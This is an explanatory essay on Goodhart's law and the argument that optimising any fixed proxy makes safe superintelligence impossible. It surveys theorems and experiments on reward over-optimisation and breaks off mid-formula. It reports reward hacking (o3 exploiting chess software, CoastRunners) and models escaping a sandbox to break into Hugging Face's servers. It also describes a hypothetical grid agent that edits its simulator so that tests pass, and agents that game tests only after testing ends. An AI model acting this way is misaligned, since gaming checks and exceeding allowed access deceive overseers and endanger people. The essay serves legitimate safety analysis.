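# Whether over-optimising a proxy objective makes safe superintelligent AI impossible

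## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI system usually optimises a proxy for what its designers want, because the designers can't write down exactly what they want. Some researchers argue that if a capable enough system optimises any such proxy, the result must be catastrophic, so safe superintelligence is impossible to build this way, or at all.

School tests are an everyday example of the problem. A school wants to educate its pupils but cannot measure education directly, so it measures test scores instead. When little depends on the scores, they track learning fairly well. If funding or pay is tied to them, teachers start to drill test technique, and scores rise faster than learning does. With enough pressure, the drilling displaces whatever the test leaves out, and pupils can end up knowing less than before while scores keep rising.

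### Goals, proxies and pressure

The *true goal* is what the designers want, written as a function G that scores every outcome. Nobody can write G down in full, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave most edge cases unstated (Maier, Maier and David, 2025, *Take Goodhart Seriously*). So the designers give the system a *proxy*, M, which a computer can evaluate, such as the number of software tests passed or the output of a model trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the relation as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Their example is citation counts, which people use to identify good scientists because "good scientist" is hard to define.

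A *maximiser* picks the available option that scores highest on its objective. Mathematicians write this rule as arg max, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it as the simplest model of optimisation. Most real systems are far from being maximisers. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the training process, or the system's own search for a plan, selects for outcomes with a high proxy score.

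*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the "Boltzmann optimiser" as an example, which gives one way to measure optimisation pressure. The optimiser starts from the *base distribution*, the spread of outcomes before any optimisation. It multiplies the probability of each outcome x by e^(k·M(x)), where M(x) is the outcome's proxy score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number k is the pressure. At k = 0 nothing changes. If there are only two outcomes, equally likely at first and with proxy scores of 0 and 1, k = 1 raises the probability of the higher-scoring one to 73%, and k = 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the other. As k grows without bound, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring outcomes and the system behaves as a maximiser.

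*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines *superintelligence* as systems more capable than humans across virtually all domains. This definition covers only ability, so it leaves open whether such a system has to be a maximiser or anything close to one, and much of the dispute depends on that question.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities and took the idea from a chapter by Keith Hoskin. She argued that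 the more everyone expects good examination results, the less those results distinguish one student from another. Campbell's law, a similar statement about social indicators, probably came before Goodhart's.

Goodhart's law implies only that a measure becomes uninformative once it is made a target. Whether pursuing that measure also does damage depends on why it failed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this failure can happen.

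*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get better players than a coach who drafts at random, but worse ones than their height led him to expect. If the true goal G and the noise ξ are independent and both normally distributed around zero, the expected value of G at proxy score m is m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is noise on average. This affects every inexact proxy, though in this simple case the expected true goal still rises with the proxy score.

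*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes outcomes into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a rule learned in ordinary weather for predicting damage from measured wind speed would underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without affecting whatever made it correlate with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks can raise them without improving what the pupils know. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

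*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue example, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Demski and Garrabrant think the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The ordering is rough, and they offer no proof of it. If it is right, a proxy working well under mild optimisation is poor evidence that it will work well under strong optimisation. The adversarial kind is especially hard to catch early, since an agent that means to game a test has reason to wait until the testing is over.

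### The over-optimisation curve

As optimisation pressure increases, the proxy score typically keeps rising, while the true-goal score rises at first, flattens, and then falls. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to optimise the proxy past the point where the true-goal score peaks.

Measuring the curve requires a computable true goal, which real cases lack. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore simulated the human judges. They took a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the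 proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to produce answers the proxy scores highly.

They measured pressure by the KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here from the untuned model to the optimised one. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

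R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and the answers are no better than the untuned model's. The researchers had settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then held in a fresh experiment with n up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also turns over, but more slowly. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation.

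Well-behaved noise cannot explain the fall, because in the regressional case above, performance on the true goal never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the downturn mainly to the extremal mechanism, which they illustrated with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then pushes the model to write answers so long that the extra words add nothing. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

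The latest work in this line, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how far a proxy can usefully be optimised with a given amount of data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore raises the useful amount of divergence, but only logarithmically. Each doubling of the comparisons adds about 0.7 units, while picking the best of 1,000 answers uses about 6.

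The 2022 curves are good evidence that a downturn happens, but they provide very little evidence about how deep it would go for a system acting in the world. The gold model is itself only a proxy for people, so the experiments don't measure any gap between the labels and what humans want. Also, the worst possible result in this setting is a bad answer to a prompt.

### Useless, harmful or catastrophic

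That depth matters, because people often run together three quite different ways for a proxy to fail.

The mildest outcome of over-optimising a proxy is that it stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *weak* Goodhart. Beyond some threshold, the proxy M keeps rising while the true goal G stays where it is. In their simplest example, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy between M and G follows an exponential distribution. The expected value of G then levels off, only slightly below its maximum if the discrepancy is small, so further selection wastes effort but does no harm.

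Under *strong* Goodhart, M and G are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so selecting harder on the proxy lowers the true goal. The downturn that Gao and colleagues measured is an example, as is the school whose drilling leaves its pupils knowing less.

The last possibility is catastrophe. The formal definitions below differ a good deal, and none of them mentions extinction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives human value to the lowest level possible in any state of the world, whatever the method of optimising. Marklund and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold no higher than what a policy chosen in total ignorance of the world would achieve. Roughly, this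 means the designers would have done better to leave the system switched off.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "strong" in one place for any decline in the goal and in another for a goal that falls to its minimum. A theorem about strong Goodhart may therefore concern a modest loss or a total one, depending on how the term is defined.

Most known failures of real systems are towards the mild end. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. In tests from 2025, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were told to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them, and they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Some cases are more serious. In July 2026,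 two OpenAI models running without safeguards for a test escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark task.

Marklund and colleagues accept that most published examples of over-optimisation are benign and that designers can typically patch the objective afterwards. They argue that this is because causing great harm takes competence. A coding agent that acts at random will struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. If they are right, we should expect weaker systems to have a mostly harmless record whether or not stronger ones are dangerous.

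### Three claims of different strength

The argument about superintelligence also comes in three strengths:

- **Some proxies are dangerous.** Hardly anyone disputes this. It calls for care in choosing and testing objectives.
- **Every fixed proxy is dangerous in the limit.** Whatever proxy the designers settle on, enough optimisation of it ends in catastrophe. Call this the *limit claim*. The word "fixed" matters, since designers who can revise the proxy while the system runs are in a different position.
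- **Safe superintelligence is impossible.** Every objective that anyone could give a superintelligent system is a proxy, so no such system can be safe. This is the *strong impossibility conclusion*.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state the limit claim in its starkest form. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" holds that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They also distinguish it from a prediction that optimisation will in fact wipe out humanity, and from an estimate of how much optimisation that would take. The limit claim could be true even if extinction required far more optimisation than anything anyone will build could apply.

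The theorems support claims of different strengths. Cross and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, some value functions that pass an alignment test are catastrophic. They do not show that training is likely to produce one. Marklund and colleagues come closer to the limit claim. They prove that, under their conditions, virtually any fixed *consequentialist objective*, meaning one that scores only outcomes and not how they came about, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.

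Yet most of those who prove or build on such results conclude that designers must limit optimisation. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy. Marklund and colleagues show that the right degree of constraint can avert catastrophe and still improve on the starting point. Aouad and colleagues describe a cap on divergence from a reference model as the consensus approach. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, because finding in advance the point where further optimisation does harm would require knowing the true goal, but they still recommend limits, either stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

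All of this is weaker than the strong impossibility conclusion. A defender of that conclusion could reply that a sufficiently constrained system may be safe only because it is no longer superintelligent. Marklund and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge that constraining capabilities also limits the value a system can produce, and they regard reducing the risk without giving up capability as an open problem. But being more capable than humans is a finite standard, and a theorem about unlimited optimisation pressure does not determine whether outcomes start to worsen before or after a system reaches it.

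## The case that any fixed proxy ends in catastrophe

The argument for the limit claim began informally, and researchers later proved parts of it in simplified mathematical models. The informal argument is that people care about many different things, that losing just one of them could ruin the value of the rest, and that a strong optimiser tends to find whatever its proxy omits or gets wrong.

### Fragile values

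Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human values reliably and in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main example is a powerful mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of doing the same thing again and again. It would work out the best possible experience and then replay it forever. He also describes a mind that cares about the feelings people enjoy, but not about whether anything real lies behind them. It would feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without ever doing so.

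Yudkowsky wrote that "A single blow and all value shatters", but immediately added that this was true of more than one possible blow, not all of them. A proxy could therefore leave out many things people care about and still produce a decent future, so long as it included the vital ones. He didn't try to prove the claim in the essay, and estimated that a full defence would rely on three-quarters of his posts for the blog Overcoming Bias. To readers who expect any superintelligence to see that endless repetition is pointless, he briefly replied that evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty for its own sake, and other minds need not share it. He thought most of them would explore only while it was useful, then stick with the best option they had found.

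One way to make fragility precise is to ask how the ingredients of the true goal G combine. If G = x + y, a future with no y keeps the value of x, but if G = x × y, that future is worthless however large x becomes. Value is fragile if some of its ingredients multiply. Conscious experience is plausibly one of these, since it is hard to see what good a future would be with nobody to experience it. Novelty is more doubtful, because someone might think a perfect day repeated for ever would still be worth a great deal. They can reject the boredom example and keep the others.

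### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the idea about optimisers. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, derives it from the *optimiser's curse*, a result in decision analysis. Suppose someone estimates the value of many options, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The option with the highest estimate is still probably overestimated, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first.

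The article's example has ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about 90% of the time.

The same thing can happen when a system picks the outcome with the highest proxy score. Since M = G + ξ, a very high score can come from a high true value, a large error or both. Selecting for high scores therefore favours large errors as well as high true values, and the chosen outcome is unusually likely to be one whose score overstates its true value. This can happen even if the system has no wish to thwart its designers. A more capable system searches more options, so it can exploit loopholes that a weaker one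 would never find.

"The Optimizer's Curse" also proposes a correction, which is to start with an expectation of how good the options are and distrust estimates far above it. According to Arbital, this works only if the starting expectation and the assumed size of the errors are accurate. If either contains a large flaw, a wide enough search will tend to find that too. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that every correction contains a flaw large enough to matter.

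The article also concedes that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. One counterexample is the regressional case with normally distributed noise, where choosing the highest proxy score is still the best strategy.

A system that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness might produce vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces and no happiness. Maximising real happiness would produce more smiles than there are now, but only a minute fraction of the number possible. This suggests that over-optimisation does damage when an outcome with little true value scores much higher on the proxy than the best outcome does. The optimiser's curse alone can't establish whether this is true of a particular proxy.

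### From omitted values to human extinction

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, traces the problem to variables that the objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. For example, a system told to minimise a building's heating bill, with no mention of temperature, would turn the heating off. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Russell calling this kind of omission one of the most common patterns.

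In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would treat human survival in much the same way. They expect the danger to come from training that produces a system pursuing something strange that nobody intended, rather than from an evil or foolish request by its makers. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, describes human extinction as a side effect, because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", as *Resources for Chapter 5* puts it. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that even an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

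Yudkowsky and Soares also return to the boredom example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They think it very unlikely that engineers would give a superintelligence every human value except novelty, since anyone that skilled could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. But they use the example to argue that getting human values almost right could still be disastrous. For a similar reason, they warn against treating an AI that behaves well 95% of the time as 95% aligned. It may be behaving well for reasons that will no longer apply once it has far more options.

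None of these three writers endorses the strong impossibility conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the target narrow but deny that it is impossible to hit. They think humanity could one day, in principle, build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to do, without anyone having to list every human value. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky uses "lethally difficult" to mean difficult in practice, with the techniques we have. He says he isn't asking for provable safety or a perfect match with human values. He would settle for an AI that did a vital engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he thinks that on our current course the AI we get would almost certainly kill everyone. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects that giving machines a fixed, known objective will become untenable, and proposes building machines that are uncertain about the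 objective.

### The argument in four premises

These writers spread their reasoning over many texts, so it is hard to tell exactly what must be true for the conclusion to follow. Kovarik and colleagues condensed their argument into four premises. They present it only as representative of the arguments in circulation and do not endorse it.

- **A1.** Any realistic attempt to specify human values in full will be imperfect, whether designers do it directly or indirectly. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in physics, and therefore hard to capture formally.
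- **A2.** Unless something constrains the system, a mis-specified goal will give it an incentive to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
- **A3.** Taken to the extreme, this disruption would cause human extinction, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would probably also object to disruption they could survive, which might give the system a reason to get rid of them first.
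- **A4.** Restrictions on what the system can do will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.

A1 has the most support, but on its own it implies only that every proxy contains some error. The case for catastrophe depends more on A2, under which almost any kind of error leads the system to compete with people for the things they need to live. A2 is plausible for goals that a system can always pursue further with more resources, such as proving as many theorems as possible, but less obvious for goals that the system can finish.

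The conclusion, the limit claim, applies only to optimisation pushed to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues also ask what a formal model would need to contain to test the four premises. No existing theorem covers them all, but one comes close to proving a version of A2.

### Why missing features fall to their minimum

The theorem comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, other things being equal, but it also uses more resources. Only states that keep total resource use within a fixed limit are possible. Each feature also has a lower bound.

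The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features and increases with each one it includes. The robot then changes the world step by step, always staying within the cost limit, until the proxy score is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot gets there. They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is short:

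1. Suppose the robot has reached the highest possible proxy score, but some missing feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy score doesn't change, because the proxy doesn't depend on the feature, but the cost goes down.
3. Spend the saving on a small increase in a feature that the proxy does include. The new state is still within the limit and has a higher proxy score.
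4. So the robot had not reached the highest score after all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

At least in this model, what Russell said happens "often" always happens, and it requires no malice or error by the robot. The result depends heavily on the shared cost limit. If the robot could leave a missing feature alone without limiting any feature in the proxy, step 3 would fail, because reducing the missing feature would free nothing for the others. A2 amounts to the claim that, for a powerful enough system, almost everything people value uses up something the system could use for its own goal.

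Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true goal is the sum of the four, subject to the constraint that their squares add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. As the system optimised the proxy, true utility rose for a while, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same happened when any other pair of the four features was used as the proxy.

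The best possible ranking scores 5 on each of the four features, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no feature can go below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on diversity and well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

### When the minimum is harmful

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome of their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal". The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example with two features, x and y, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming). The cost limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true goal is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If neither feature can fall below zero, maximising the proxy leads to x = 0 and y = 5, with a true value of 10, which is the highest possible. People do care about x here, but the resources used for each unit of it would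 do twice as much good if spent on y.

To show that minimising features guarantees harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that are within the cost limit and at least that good is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. For sets of this kind, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will therefore eventually reach states that are either over the cost limit or worse than the chosen level. Neth's example fails the condition because someone can keep trading x for y forever without lowering the total value.

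Their second theorem is that for any level of utility, however bad, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility to that level or below, provided that compactness holds and some missing feature can fall far enough. The proof starts with the set of all states better than that level. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can cut a missing feature further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score. The resulting state scores higher than anything in the set, so it must lie outside it. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must therefore eventually leave the set.

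They also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are the most natural reason to expect compactness. If the benefit of each extra unit of a feature, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, compactness follows under some technical conditions, including that the features contribute separately to value and cost. Many things people want seem to have diminishing returns. The tenth hour of entertainment in a day is worth less than the first, and a system that keeps replacing sleep with entertainment will eventually make people worse off.

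### A worked example

Neth's main example shows both how the theorem works and where it stops. Let x be happiness and y be beauty. True value is x + y, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Neither feature can fall below zero. Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so the best state balances the two at x = y ≈ 3.32, with a total value of about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

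Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6. The optimiser maximises x, so it ends at about (4.25, 0), where the value is 4.25. One possible route shows the familiar over-optimisation curve. At first there is slack in the budget, so the optimiser can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y. This raises the value to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that, any further increase in x requires reducing y. At (4, 2) the value is back to 6, and raising x by the final quarter of a unit reduces y from 2 to 0.

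If the world instead starts at (2, 2), with a value of 4, the optimiser ends in the same place, but the world is slightly better off than it was at the start. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the theorem alone. The outcome depends on the starting point and on the floor under y, which stops the optimiser from lowering y any further. If y could fall to −10, the final value would be about −5.7, and both worlds would end up far worse off.

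Neth objects that compactness is too weak. The theorem implies that optimising a proxy would be terrible if some feature missing from the proxy could fall far enough, but it doesn't establish whether any real feature can.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can never fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states extends to infinity when we ignore the lower bounds. This matters for arguments about extinction, since many people think there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth uses an S-shaped function to squeeze the values in his example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser behaves exactly as before and does the same kind of damage.

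This second objection weakens the theorem less than it might seem. The part of the proof that derives a loss treats each level of utility separately, so it needs compactness only at that level. In Neth's squeezed example, every level above zero still meets this requirement, so if y can fall far enough, the optimiser will still drive utility arbitrarily close to zero. The objection about lower bounds is harder to answer because it depends on facts about the world that the model does not specify.

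### Neth's replacements

Neth proposes two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is best for the true goal, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the missing features to their minimum, so under this condition it can't lead to a best state. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed pot of resources, where the proxy represents only some of them. It would be surprising if the best deal left everyone who was unrepresented with nothing.

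The happiness and beauty example meets the condition from either starting point. The condition therefore guarantees only that the optimiser will miss the best outcome, and the world may still improve.

*Actual Balance* holds if some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave the world worse off than it is today. In the example, the condition holds at (3, 3), where optimisation does leave the world worse off, and fails at (2, 2), where it does not. The condition requires less than compactness does, since it only needs a ranking of states from better to worse. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain from making each paper slightly less significant, but no number of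 papers would make up for all of them being worthless.

Actual Balance gives a clear account of when proxy optimisation does harm, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem establishes that the feature left out of the proxy will go to its minimum, and the condition is that this would be worse than the present. Whether the condition holds has to be judged separately for each proxy. The limit claim would require showing that every proxy designers could use leaves out at least one feature that meets the condition.

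Neth points out that these results concern only the long run. Without more assumptions about the path, they don't establish how quickly the harm arrives or whether the world gets better first. Events outside the optimiser's control might also stop it from driving every feature missing from the proxy to its minimum, though he thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

### Missing a value and misjudging it

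The theorems cover proxies that omit a feature completely, but many proxies are wrong in other ways. For instance, a reward model trained on people's judgements may respond to everything the judges noticed but give some of it the wrong weight. Neth acknowledges that the model behind the theorems does not cover a proxy with the right features and the wrong weights.

The difference can be very large. The table shows the true value for several proxies once the optimiser has finished, using Neth's cost limit and true goal.

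| Proxy | True value if y can fall to 0 | True value if y can fall to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| x (omits y) | 4.25 | −5.68 |
| x + 0.1y (a tenth of the right weight on y) | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| x + 2y (twice the right weight on y) | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| x + y (the true goal) | 6.64 | 6.64 |

Giving beauty a tenth of its proper weight loses about a quarter of the best possible value, and the loss is the same however far beauty could fall. Leaving beauty out allows the optimiser to push it to its lowest possible level. Even a small weight protects beauty, because the last gains in the other feature require giving up so much beauty that the optimiser stops short of them. If the rate of trade-off between the two features were constant, this protection would disappear, and a small weight might be no better than none.

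This makes the limit claim harder to defend for proxies in general, since A1 implies only that they will be imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this point, arguing that partially loading human values into an AI is not the same as loading all of them with a low weight. They accept that an AI might pick up a slight preference for something like "free people getting what they want", but doubt that it would be the right preference. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or it might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences. On their view, a small weight on roughly the right thing usually amounts to leaving out what matters. The toy model can't settle this, because it assumes that the y in the proxy is the same y that people care about.

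### Effort under an incomplete evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder kind of neglect. They build on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang assume that an AI system has limited effort to spend, that its work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system responds to the evaluation.

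Unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, their system partly shares the designers' goal. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives its behaviour. If the designers give a quality the weight w and the evaluation gives it the weight r, the system acts as though its weight were

λr + (1 − λ)w

The first term disappears for an unmeasured quality, leaving (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they would in the best allocation, and typically get less, so the total value of the work falls short of the best possible. This holds for any training method if the evaluation is incomplete and λ is above zero.

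The shortfall can be small. For example, a system might have ten units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, only one of which is measured. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, λ is one half, and the evaluation gives the measured quality its proper weight. The best split is five units each. The system spends eight on the measured quality and two on the other, and the total value is about 5% below the best possible.

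Wang and Huang note that the system will put some effort into every quality if the first bit of effort on each is valuable enough, as it is when value grows with the square root of effort. Otherwise the system may put no effort into some qualities. The distortion is smaller if qualities are correlated. For example, careful reasoning may improve both accuracy, which an evaluation measures, and coherence, which it doesn't. If λ were exactly 1, which Wang and Huang rule out, the system would have no reason to spend effort on unmeasured qualities.

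They also argue that the problem grows without bound as systems get more tools. The number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and it becomes infeasible to evaluate them all, so under their assumptions the evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters. But in their model, lower coverage need not mean a bigger loss. If there are many equally important qualities and everything else is as in the example above, the loss is about 5% when the evaluation covers half of them, but only about 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. In the second case the system discounts nearly all the qualities equally, so it gets the balance between them almost right. Their claim about growing harm therefore needs a further assumption, for example that λ rises as systems become more capable.

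### Why a shortfall is not yet a catastrophe

Wang and Huang compare the outcome with the best one possible, and almost everything people do falls short of that. A hospital that neglects some unmeasured part of its patients' care may still be much better than no hospital. Neth distinguishes *ideal proxy loss*, the gap between the best possible outcome and the one the proxy produces, from *actual proxy loss*, the gap between the present and the outcome the proxy produces. In his happiness and beauty example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 whether the starting point is (3, 3) or (2, 2). The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) but −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

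Even an actual loss may be modest. A catastrophe requires a missing feature whose minimum would be disastrous and an optimiser able to push it there. This is why fragility of value matters. If we changed only how values combine in Neth's example, so that true value were x × y, the optimiser would act as before, but true value would fall from 9 to 0 starting at (3, 3), and from 4 to 0 starting at (2, 2).

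A website that neglects the diversity of its content can do only limited damage, because it controls little else. A superintelligence might control the air people breathe and the land that grows their food. A proxy that omitted human survival would then be lethal if the system pursued it far enough, even if no other value were fragile. But human survival is one of the first things designers would think to include. The limit claim therefore needs a reason to believe that every proxy will leave out something vital, or will include it in a form that a powerful optimiser can satisfy without giving people what they meant. Part of the answer depends on how much information a safe objective must contain, which Marklund and colleagues have tried to work out.

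## The case from how much a safe objective must say

Designers can usually patch a proxy after seeing it fail, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to find and rule out in advance. Their March 2026 paper formalises this argument by proving that, under certain conditions, a proxy that contains too little information about the true goal leads a perfect maximiser to catastrophe on average. The amount of information needed can be enormous.

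### Acting in ignorance and pursuing the wrong goal

The model starts with a set of possible outcomes, each a full record of what happens. For a coding agent, an outcome would include every prompt, every piece of incoming data and every log. A policy is a rule for acting, and the environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The true goal G gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designers supply the proxy M before the agent knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

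Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent chooses its policy knowing nothing about the environment or the goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true score that a policy chosen this way can achieve.

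Alternatively, an agent might know the environment perfectly but maximise a reward function unrelated to what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to produce camera images that an untrained network scores highly. The best expected true score in this case is the *primordial value*. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value, because few of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are good for people.

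Performance is catastrophic below a safety threshold V†, which can be anywhere from slightly above the primordial value to the contemporary value. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy score improves while the risk of a serious blackout rises.

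In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a follow-up from November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise the yardstick based on an unrelated goal. It isn't obvious what an agent with such a goal would do to the world, so it isn't clear that the yardstick marks a catastrophe. They replace the contemporary value with the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the primordial value with the value of a very simple sequence of states that has no connection to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks, or one containing only air. Replacing a city that someone had spent years building with either of these would plainly be a catastrophe for the builder, though a world full of structures they detested would be worse. The new definition is clearer, but it leaves open whether a capable agent with the wrong goal would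 cause this much damage.

### The theorem

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments it might turn out to be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true score under the same conditions. If maximising the proxy gives an expected true score of at least V†, then

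I(G; M) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b)

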